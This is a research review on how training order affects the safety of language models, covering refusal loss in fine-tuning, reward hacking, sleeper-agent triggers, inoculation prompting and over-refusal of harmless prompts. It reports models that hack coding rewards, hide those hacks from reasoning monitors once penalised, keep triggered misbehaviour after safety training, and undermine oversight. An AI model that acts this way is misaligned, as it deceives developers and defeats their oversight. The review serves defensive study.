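Including safety data from the start lets the restraint develop alongside the behaviour. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak and colleagues, 2023) is an early example, in which models with roughly 100 million parameters learned from human preferences during pretraining. Sam and colleagues report that these models produced less toxic text than models that learned the preferences in fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues later combined filtering, rewritten texts, refusals and harm tags to train SafeLM, which became much more robust to fine-tuning on harmless data.

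Minder and colleagues compared SafeLM with their own models of the same size. SafeLM had a lower attack success rate, but it refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, while their models refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, it refused 17.3% of harmless prompts, but its attack success rate rose. SafeLM's apparent firmness therefore came partly from refusing more prompts of every kind, and that firmness depended on post-training as well as on the early start.

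Filtering training data aims to prevent a model from learning the behaviour at all. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied this to dangerous technical knowledge, including knowledge about biological risks, so that later tampering could recover less of it. The order of learning then matters much less, because a model that has lost its refusals still lacks the information.

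Filtering works less well as a substitute for refusal. The model that Sam and colleagues trained only on safe text was the least safe of their base models. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because attack success rates mostly reflect how readily a model complies with harmful requests, while removing technical knowledge is meant to limit the damage if it does. A model can comply readily and still have little dangerous knowledge to offer.

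Tice and colleagues instead filtered out most discussion of AI systems. This lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 31% in the base model, but only from 35% to 31% after post-training. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems helped much more, even when the negative discussion stayed in.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and keeps toxic text in pretraining. A model that has seen such text can represent toxicity more clearly, which gives later training or steering a better target. This strategy deliberately teaches the behaviour first and relies on later restraint, so it would be a poor choice for knowledge that is dangerous as soon as the restraint fails.

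Tice and colleagues found a result that fits this idea. When they added documents about AI systems behaving badly throughout pretraining, the base model chose misaligned actions slightly more often than a model trained without them (51% against 45%). After both models went through the same post-training, the one that had seen the documents chose misaligned actions less often (27% against 35%). They suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target.

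The same kind of text had the opposite effect when models saw it late. Models that saw it only in midtraining or just afterwards still chose the misaligned action on 45% and 46% of questions after post-training. The model that saw it early ended up safer despite seeing about eleven times as many of these documents, which would be unexpected if only the number of documents mattered. However, that model's misalignment rate began to fall during midtraining, while it was still receiving bad examples, and Tice and colleagues could not explain why. An experiment could test their suggestion directly by adding the same number of documents at each point and measuring how clearly each base model represents misaligned behaviour before post-training begins.

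## Training a model to stop a behaviour it has already learned

In some experiments, a model first learns an unwanted behaviour and researchers then train it to stop, so the order is known. If researchers no longer find the behaviour in later tests, it may be gone, it may survive in situations the training did not cover, or the model may continue it less openly. Ordinary safety tests often cannot distinguish these outcomes, so what researchers can conclude depends heavily on how they look for the behaviour afterwards.

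### Equal refusals after different histories

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They used 1,000 prompts, each with a safe answer and a harmful one. They trained one copy only on the safe answers, and the other on the harmful answers first and then on the same safe answers.

Both copies then refused almost all of the 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, and the average attack success rate was below 0.5% for every model and training history. Yang and colleagues then trained both copies on the harmful answers and tested them again during this training.

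| Model | 200 examples, safe answers only | 200 examples, harmful answers first | 1,000 examples, safe answers only | 1,000 examples, harmful answers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 18.5% | 25.4% | 26.7% | 29.6% |
| 4B | 32.9% | 44.8% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7B | 43.3% | 47.3% | 45.8% | 51.5% |

*Attack success rate after the final harmful training, by number of harmful examples and by what the model had trained on before. Each figure is an average of three training runs.*

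The copies with earlier harmful training lost their refusals faster at first, so safety training had not fully removed its effect. The evidence is clearest in the 4B model, where the gap between copies with and without that training was 12 points after 200 examples and had closed by 800. In the 7B model, the early gap of 4 points was smaller than the variation between training runs. Earlier harmful training also explains only part of the loss, since the 4B copy without it still complied with a third of the requests after 200 examples.

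Two missing controls make the gap hard to interpret. The final harmful training reused the answers from the first harmful stage, so the models may have been relearning particular answers rather than a general readiness to comply. Also, no copy was trained on 1,000 harmless examples before its safety training, so some of the gap could come from the extra training. Testing both explanations would require training one copy on harmless examples first and using new harmful examples in the final stage for every copy.

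The safety training was also short. It used batches of 64 examples, while the harmful training used batches of 4, so one pass through the data updated the weights about 16 times for safety and 250 times for harm. Both used the same learning rate. A longer safety stage might have removed more of the harmful behaviour.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the models before the final harmful training. They translated each internal state into the 20 words it most favoured and counted those that named a harmful goal or a means to it. Models with a harmful history had more such words on average at all three sizes, but the largest average difference was about 0.1 words in 20. In a few categories of harm, they had fewer.

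### Safety training on chat after cheating on code

In reinforcement learning, a model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. On a coding problem, for instance, it can make the program exit before the tests run, so no test fails. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned such hacks in the company's own training environments. The models then misbehaved in ways the training had not directly rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious actors and trying to undermine oversight. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of misconduct leads to broad misconduct like this.

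Anthropic's researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training, based on human feedback and chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result, which was that misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests but persisted on agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions rather than just answering. On some of those tasks, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained. The safety training had confined the misbehaviour to certain situations, so a developer who tested only chat would have concluded that it was gone.

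The learning argument suggests that training on chat prompts corrects the errors a model makes in chat, and that the correction carries over to agentic tasks only to the extent that the model uses the same internal mechanisms for both. Safety training that included agentic tasks might therefore correct more of the model's errors.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar but much weaker effect in a simpler experiment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws, which is known to cause emergent misalignment, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" They then repeated the questions with a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, that asked for each answer as a piece of Python text. The misaligned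 share rose about tenfold, to 0.41%, and only two of the eight questions had substantial rates. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with this prompt.

Mixing the same two kinds of data in a single training stage left far more misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o still looked safe without the coding prompt, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt was included. Good examples therefore seem to have worked much better after the bad ones than alongside them. The comparison is rough because the amounts of data may have differed, but it counts against the idea that a restraint is always weaker when the model learns it later.

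### Behaviours planted behind a trigger

Later training can fail almost completely to remove a behaviour that a model has already learned. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved maliciously only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Under some conditions, this behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well on prompts chosen to make it misbehave.

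The learning argument offers a possible reason. A sleeper agent already behaves well when the trigger is absent, so safety training without the trigger has few errors to correct. The model trained on insecure code, however, also misbehaved in ordinary conversation. Chat training could correct it there, and some of that correction evidently carried over to prompts about code. This explanation is inferred from the two sets of results, and neither study tested it.

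More recent work shows that such a trigger can form without anyone planting it. In the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues, the models learned to associate misconduct with features of the training data, such as a code template. A tester who doesn't know what was in the data would struggle to guess which feature to try. Dubiński and colleagues also cite Lasnier and colleagues (2026), who studied models with a planted trigger that makes them switch language. The attention heads that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally represent the output language. If harmful triggers work the same way, a developer could not remove one by finding and deleting a separate module.

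### Preventing the hacking or reframing it

Developers can also intervene while the model is learning to hack, rather than repairing it later. They can fix the training environment so that hacks no longer earn the reward, or they can use inoculation prompting, which in this case means telling the model that the hack is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to hack, but it may not learn that it is the kind of model that breaks rules. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method reduced misalignment by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's experiments, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

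In an independent replication, Jose and Stastny (2026, *Shallow Beliefs*) compared repairing the training environment with inoculation. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so an honest solution would normally fail. The prompt described possible hacks. Without any countermeasure, models that learned to hack became more misaligned on other evaluations, which included opportunities to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague. Models trained in a repaired environment, where the hacks did not work, showed no such increase. Inoculated models learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never had.

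Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same idea before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model's answers about hacking became approving and stayed so when challenged. But it learned to hack sooner than models that had not been trained on the documents, and became more misaligned once it did. Its average misalignment score across ten measures ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in different runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

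Acting earlier therefore made things worse here, although the documents' content was similar to the successful prompt's. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association but don't easily override an existing one, in this case between hacking and misconduct. In support of this, documents that linked hacking to particular ethical views did make models adopt those views when they learned to hack. Their suggestion might also explain why *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* had more success with a similar approach, since newly taught words have few existing associations to override. But that study used fine-tuning on risky advice rather than reinforcement learning, so the difference in results may have another cause.

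A replication at the UK government's AI Security Institute found less support for inoculation prompting. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom trained OLMo 3 models and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on hackable coding tasks. Most models learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but misalignment varied a lot between models and tests. The researchers then tried six versions of the prompt on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Inoculation gave no clear benefit, and on two tests misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts.

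These results may be compatible. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that inoculation works by interrupting an association between hacking and misconduct that the model learned in pretraining. Golechha and colleagues suspect that weaker open models have less of this association. If so, hacking would lead to other misconduct less often in those models, and inoculation would have less to prevent.

Inoculation can also leave a model that still misbehaves when its prompt contains a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched details of Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. They trained other copies with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these copies rarely or never called themselves Hitler without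 a system prompt, but almost always did when given the training prompt. Some also called themselves Hitler when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

The risk seems lower when training is more like reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that presented this as expected. When another model had written the training answers, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time under the original prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, the rate was 11.6%, and prompts that only resembled the original had no effect. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%, although part of that drop appeared even when the reasoning was left blank. Anthropic's training used both the model's own answers and written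 reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked better there.

### A penalty that fell on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. If shortcuts still earn a reward, the model does better by taking them without mentioning them.

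Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

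If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, there would have been 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. Unmentioned hacks would therefore have about quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth. The frequency of hacking terms fell much more than that, perhaps because the model also wrote less about each hack.

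In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the earlier run. The figures do not show whether the penalty also slowed the growth of hacking, because hacking might have grown even faster without it. The model learned mainly to restrain its mentions of hacking. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

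Models can also learn to hack without saying so in their reasoning, even when no penalty targets that reasoning. Golechha and colleagues compared OLMo models trained with and without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Both kinds hacked, but those trained with the penalty more often described an honest attempt in their reasoning before submitting a hack. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to its original style while the reward changed the answer. The researchers treat this as tentative because they compared only a few runs. They also found less misalignment in the models trained with the penalty, but warn that it may just have been harder to detect.

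### Two kinds of refusal in both orders

The order of training can also matter when both stages teach a restraint. In comparing safety refusals with knowledge refusals, Son and colleagues also trained three finished assistants on both kinds, in each order.

| Model and order | General knowledge | Maths | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 63% | 66% | 21% | 26% |
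| Unanswerable questions first | 62% | 67% | 69% | 15% |
| Safety first | 47% | 35% | 95% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 69% | 63% | 12% | 35% |
| Unanswerable questions first | 70% | 70% | 64% | 18% |
| Safety first | 61% | 60% | 95% | 66% |
| Gemma-2-9B, before | 71% | 48% | 57% | 83% |
| Unanswerable questions first | 70% | 52% | 73% | 32% |
| Safety first | 60% | 45% | 92% | 84% |

*The first two columns give accuracy on the MMLU and GSM8K tests. The harmful requests come from AdvBench and the harmless ones from XSTest.*

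Models trained on safety data first refused more harmful requests, but they also refused most harmless ones and lost general ability. The loss was large in Llama, while Qwen's maths score fell by only about 2 points. Models trained on safety data last kept nearly all their general ability and refused fewer harmless requests than before. Shuffling both kinds of data together gave general-knowledge scores between those of the two orders.

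Son and colleagues suggest that starting with safety training suppresses answers broadly, before training on unanswerable questions can make refusals more selective. Their single-stage results support a different explanation for Llama and Qwen. After safety training alone, Llama refused 12% of harmless requests and Qwen 20%. After training on unanswerable questions alone, they refused 60% and 55%. The safety data also taught the models not to refuse harmless requests, so safety training could correct the excess refusals from the other training only when it came last. This explanation fits Gemma less well, because Gemma refused 80% of harmless requests after safety training alone.

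The last training stage alone cannot explain all the lost ability either. Llama scored 57% on general knowledge after safety training alone and 66% after training on unanswerable questions alone, but 47% after safety training followed by training on unanswerable questions. Some of this loss may be excess refusal rather than lost knowledge. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the model trained in this order declined to answer half the time, compared with 30% for the model trained in the reverse order.

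## Whether lateness explains why safety training is easily lost

Assistants can lose many of their refusals through benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data such as maths problems or general instructions. This may happen because safety training usually comes late. It may also happen because safety training uses far less data than pretraining and may change only a small part of the network. Another possibility is that developers fine-tune the model with settings that would damage any behaviour.

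### How much refusal is lost

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open assistants on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. They did the same with versions of each assistant that had received extra safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples.

| Model | Extra safety examples | Attack success rate | General knowledge |
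|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5% → 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1% → 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0% → 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7% → 68.7% |

*Each entry gives the value before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. General knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.*

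Qwen lost most of its refusals but only 3 to 5 points of general knowledge. Llama lost about 14 to 16 points of general knowledge. After 5,000 examples, its score was close to guessing, so that result doesn't show a loss specific to safety. Llama gives clearer evidence of such a loss when trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. After 5,000 examples with LoRA, the standard Llama assistant complied with 44.8% of harmful requests, but its general knowledge had fallen by only about 3 points.

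Fine-tuning does not always weaken safety training. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that many studies choose their fine-tuning settings arbitrarily. They used LoRA to train four assistants on tasks with checkable answers, and looked at the final checkpoint because it usually had the best accuracy and developers would probably use it. At that checkpoint, the two 8-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers about as often as they had before fine-tuning. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave fewer, and only a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave more. Safety had generally worsened during the first two passes through the data and then recovered.

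Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that some reported losses of safety may be scoring errors. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automated judge counted many of these answers as unsafe. The same error could inflate the measured loss of safety in any model that fine-tuning has badly damaged, perhaps including Llama after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples.

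### What each explanation predicts

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists many proposed explanations for why safety training is easily lost, but none of them is lateness itself. They include safety training that affects only the first few tokens of an answer, the dominance of pretraining data, and similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety data. Lateness does matter for two behaviours, but ordinary safety training does not resemble either of them.

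| Explanation | Behaviour trained late on much data | Behaviour trained early on little data |
|---|---|---|
| Recency: models forget first what they learned last | Easily lost | Lasts |
| Dose: behaviours from small datasets give way | Lasts | Easily lost |
| Curvature: later training bends into sensitive weights | Depends on how the weights support it | Depends on how the weights support it |
| Routing: the behaviour relies on a narrow path to the output | Depends on the path | Depends on the path |
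| Settings: later training changes the weights too roughly | Depends on the later training | Depends on the later training |

Recency and dose make opposite predictions here, but both predict that ordinary safety training will be fragile, because it is both late and small.

### Last learned, first forgotten

In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) compared the order in which a model learns with the order in which it forgets. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice tasks, then trained it on the same questions with randomly chosen answers. For each question, they recorded when the model's confidence in the right answer fell to 60%. They then trained it on the correct answers again and recorded when its confidence returned to that level. The questions it relearned first tended to be the ones it had forgotten last. The link was modest but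 consistent across tasks.

This is weak evidence about lateness, because every question was available from the start of training. The questions that the model learned first may have been easier, and easy questions could be slow to forget regardless of the order in which they appeared. The random answers also contradicted what the model had learned, whereas benign fine-tuning contains no harmful requests. A test of recency would need to vary when each question first appears.

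Zhang and colleagues also found that how much the model forgot depended more on which task they tested than on which task they had trained it on with random answers. Training on random answers to science questions left the model good at other science questions but damaged its ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some abilities therefore seem easily damaged by many kinds of later training, for reasons unrelated to when the model learned them.

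Other studies of forgetting give little support to the idea that models lose what they learned most recently more easily. *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023) describes the opposite: language models that learned one type of fact after another mostly kept only the newest. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports how well models remembered a batch of text after further training. They remembered slightly more if they had seen the batch more often, but the order of the batches made little difference. In the OLMo-2 experiment that varied the order of safety text and web text, refusal lasted better when the safety text came last.

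*Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model's internal states encode how recently it trained on something. This does not show that the model forgets recent material first.

### The pull of the larger dataset

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that safety training is easily lost because it uses less data than pretraining. They attribute the loss to elasticity, a model's tendency to return towards its pretraining, which Tice and colleagues saw no sign of. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data. A model with limited capacity compresses the data best overall by prioritising the largest dataset, so when it is trained on new data, its compression of the smallest dataset worsens most.

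They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both springs, and the weaker one stretches further. For a model, the relation is

F ∝ size of dataset × change in KL divergence

F corresponds to the force and is the same for every dataset. The last term is how much further the new training moves the model's predictions from that dataset's distribution. The dataset's size corresponds to the spring's stiffness, so a larger dataset pulls harder for the same displacement.

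Suppose a model has trained on 1 trillion tokens of general text and 100 million tokens of safety data. Fine-tuning should move the model away from each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If it moves the model 0.00001 nats further from the general text, it should move it about 0.1 nats further from the safety data, which is 10,000 times smaller. With ten times as much safety data, the second shift would be about 0.01 nats. The underlying theorem gives only orders of magnitude, and it assumes that the fine-tuning dataset is much smaller than the safety dataset.

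The formula has no term for the order of training. Ji and colleagues treat all the data as one pool, so 100 million tokens of safety data would be equally fragile whether they came at the start of training or at the end. This is a weakness of the theory, because real training goes through the data in sequence, and a model that has just finished safety training may not be the best compressor of everything it has seen.

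In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate the others. Returning to an earlier checkpoint always gave a lower loss than moving to a later one, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). In a second experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster.

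Going by the formula alone, a larger safety dataset should make safety sturdier. Ji and colleagues explain the faster deterioration by how far the extra safety training had moved the model from its pretrained state. Both effects may exist, but if they do, the theory is hard to test without knowing which is larger.

They also found that TinyLlama, a small open model, initially deteriorated faster when safety training followed 3 trillion tokens of pretraining rather than 2 trillion. This fits the dose and recency accounts equally well, because more pretraining also makes the safety training later.

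Guo's experiment varied the amount of safety data without changing the stage at which the model received it. Using 10,000 extra safety examples instead of 256 lowered the attack success rate after benign fine-tuning by 26 percentage points in Llama but only 5 in Qwen. More data reduced the loss of safety training but fell far short of preventing it. Both models had already been through their developers' safety training, so the ratio between the larger and smaller total amounts of safety training was less than 10,000 to 256.

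If elasticity is the cause, benign fine-tuning should move a model back towards its pretrained version and not just away from the assistant. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning models on harmless instructions. They sorted the examples by gradient size, which determines how strongly each example changes the weights, and trained models on different fifths of the data.

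| Model | Examples used | KL divergence from pretrained model | KL divergence from assistant | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

*Before fine-tuning, the attack success rates were 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama.*

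Training on the examples with large gradients left both models closer to their pretrained versions and less safe, as elasticity predicts. But Bach and colleagues found that the gradients of these examples pointed only slightly more towards the pretrained weights than those of other examples, and only in the last layer. Leaving out the examples with the largest gradients preserved much more of the models' safety, so the results are useful as a defence even if elasticity is wrong.

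### Training that bends into sensitive weights

A model has billions of weights, and its safety seems to depend on relatively few directions, which are combinations of weight changes. An update for an unrelated task should almost always miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that updates do miss them at first, but that training then bends into them. Their theory requires three conditions:

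1. Safety depends on a few directions in which small changes to the weights sharply change the model's answers.
2. The first fine-tuning updates hardly move the weights in those directions.
3. As the weights change, the fine-tuning loss begins to push them in those directions.

A network with two weights can illustrate the argument. Let the new task depend on u and safety on v, with both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be

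loss = ½(u − 1)² + c·u·v

Here c measures how strongly the task links the two weights. The push on v is −c·u, which is zero at the start, so only u moves. After a short time t, u has grown to about t and the push on v is about −c·t. By then v has drifted by about −c·t²/2. If moving v costs ½λv² in safety, where λ measures how sharply safety depends on v, then

damage to safety ≈ λc²t⁴ ÷ 8

Springer and colleagues prove that, under their three conditions, damage in a large network grows at least in proportion to the fourth power of time early in training. At that rate, doubling the training time multiplies the drift by 4 and the damage by 16, so a smooth process could look like a sudden collapse. They also assume that the model is already optimal on the safety behaviour, but say a weaker assumption would be enough.

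The theory does not depend on when the model learned the behaviour. Fine-tuning could damage something learned on the first day of pretraining in the same way, if a few sharp directions supported it.

The experiments support parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues used the Fisher information matrix to measure how strongly a model's predictions of safe answers change when its weights move in each direction. A few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. When they fine-tuned all the weights of two models on seven datasets, the datasets that damaged safety more generally moved the weights further in the sensitive directions. One dataset did not fit this pattern, and when they fine-tuned with LoRA, they found no clear relationship.

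These comparisons used the total change in the weights, so they can't show whether training moved the weights in the sensitive directions from the start or only later. They also don't test the fourth-power law, which would require measuring the damage at several points during training. Springer and colleagues describe degradation as unavoidable under their conditions, but one Llama model's harmfulness score was 1.11 on a five-point scale before LoRA training on maths problems or dialogue summaries and 1.10 afterwards.

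Guo and colleagues' results are relevant to the second condition. They fine-tuned Llama on harmless examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with its safety training. The attack success rate still exceeded 50% in every version, though it was usually lower than with random examples. Avoiding an initial conflict is evidently not enough to preserve safety training. But their measure of conflict differs from the one in the theory, so we can't conclude from these results that the updates later bent towards safety.

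### A narrow path from recognition to refusal

Guo and colleagues suggest that safety training mainly teaches a model to link its existing recognition of harm to refusal. In their account, this link depends on a narrow path near the output. Benign fine-tuning disrupts the path but leaves the recognition of harm mostly intact.

To look for a surviving refusal signal, researchers applied the model's final output step to its internal states at earlier layers, which shows roughly which words score highest at each stage. In the safe Llama model, refusal words overtook compliant ones in the late layers. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal signal was still present and the scores of refusal words still rose, but those of compliant words rose earlier and further.

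They then used activation patching to move internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. A patch at the final layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words. This figure is weak evidence that late layers matter, because almost all the computation of the next token is complete by the final layer, so a patch there would transfer nearly any difference between two models, wherever it arose. The growth of the effect over the preceding layers is better evidence.

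Guo and colleagues also measured the Fisher matrix, using gradients of the probability of a refusal. After benign fine-tuning, the model's sensitivity to changes in part of its last layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. They interpret this as disruption of the refusal path. However, these gradients are small when a refusal is almost certain and grow as refusal becomes less likely. The increase may therefore be partly a result of losing refusal rather than its cause.

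The routing account does explain why refusal comes back so quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 safety examples were enough. Even without retraining, making the answer start with a refusal phrase lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra examples. A fixed phrase adds no knowledge of what is harmful, so the models must still have had much of what they needed to refuse. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* similarly concludes that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the network instead of erasing it.

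Fast recovery would be stronger evidence that refusal had survived if there were a comparison model that had never had safety training. If ten examples could teach that model to refuse too, the speed would show only that refusal is easy to learn. Testing the recovered models on harmless requests would show whether they could again tell harmful requests from harmless ones or had just learned to refuse more of everything.

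A model must be able to recognise harm before safety training can connect that recognition to a refusal, so the connection forms late. But it is easily lost because it is narrow. A broader connection formed equally late should last longer, and developers may be able to build one by extending refusal training beyond the first few tokens of a response.

### Gentler fine-tuning

How much refusal a model loses also depends on how developers carry out the later training. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, adjusted the learning rate, batch size and other settings while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless instructions. The attack success rate after fine-tuning fell from 16.0% to 4.6%, with similar scores for following instructions. Averaging the weights over the course of training, starting from the original safe weights, lowered it to about 3%. The update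 for this average is

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

When η is close to 1, the average of the weights moves slowly, so an abrupt change in the current weights affects it less. Kim and colleagues think that a safe model lies in a "safety basin", a region of similar weights that all give safe behaviour, and that rough updates push the model out of this region.

The result also depended on the dataset. After training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another set of harmless instructions, the attack success rate was 0%, and after 50,000 it was 0.19%. ORCA resembled the safety data slightly more than the other datasets did, but Kim and colleagues considered the similarity far too low to explain the whole difference.

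Careful training settings do not always prevent the loss of safety training. *DataRx* (2026) reports substantial losses in a Mistral model with weak initial safety, even at a conservative learning rate. Higher rates generally gave better accuracy on the new task, so developers have a reason to use them. In Guo's experiments, LoRA prevented most of the loss after training on 100 examples but much less after 5,000. The type of training may matter too. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers maintains safety, although refusal fell during such training in the OLMo-2 arithmetic experiment.

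Researchers in continual learning, which studies how to teach a network new tasks without making it forget old ones, have developed more direct methods for protecting earlier training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, then used six of these methods while fine-tuning it on harmless tasks.

| Method | How it protects safety | Attack success after maths | Maths score | Attack success after coding |
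|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No protection | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% |
| DER | Replays safety examples and preserves the safe model's logits on them | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| Refresh Learning | Replays safety examples, with a small unlearning step before each update | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| A-GEM | Corrects updates that would raise the loss on stored safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
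| LwF | Keeps internal states close to the safe model's on the new data | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% |
| MagMax | Merges the weight changes from both stages | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% |

The safety training was equally late and large in every row, but attack success after maths training ranged from 0.2% to 66%. Lateness alone is therefore not enough to cause a large loss of safety training.

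The success of DER and similar methods is compatible with several explanations. DER, which stands for Dark Experience Replay, minimises

loss = error on new task + λ × squared change in logits on stored safety examples

λ sets the weight given to safety. The stored examples amounted to 5% of the new task's data. Replaying them adds safety data and keeps it recent. In terms of the small model of copying, training with replay also continues to correct the model when its refusals weaken.

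Learning without Forgetting (LwF) separates the explanations better because it replays no safety examples. It only penalises changes to the model's final internal states while the model learns the new task, and this preserved most of the refusals. The result fits the idea that benign fine-tuning damages safety training by disturbing states near the output. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) protects individual weights according to importance values fixed at the start. It did poorly after maths training, which would be expected under the curvature account if the sensitive directions shift during training, but a penalty that was too weak would also explain it.

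In a harder test by Alssum and colleagues, a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful. After training on maths, the protected models refused more requests that looked harmful but weren't. DER's model refused 14.4% of them and LwF's 3.0%, compared with 1.3% for the unprotected model. DER still worked when more of the data was harmful, but LwF failed once the share reached 20%, when 55.6% of attacks succeeded.

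### Whether lateness is needed

Recency is the only one of the five explanations that requires safety training to come late. The dose explanation requires a small dataset, the curvature and routing explanations require a behaviour that depends on a narrow part of the network, and the settings explanation requires only rough later training. Recency also has the weakest evidence, because the study of learning and forgetting orders did not vary the point at which the model first saw the material.

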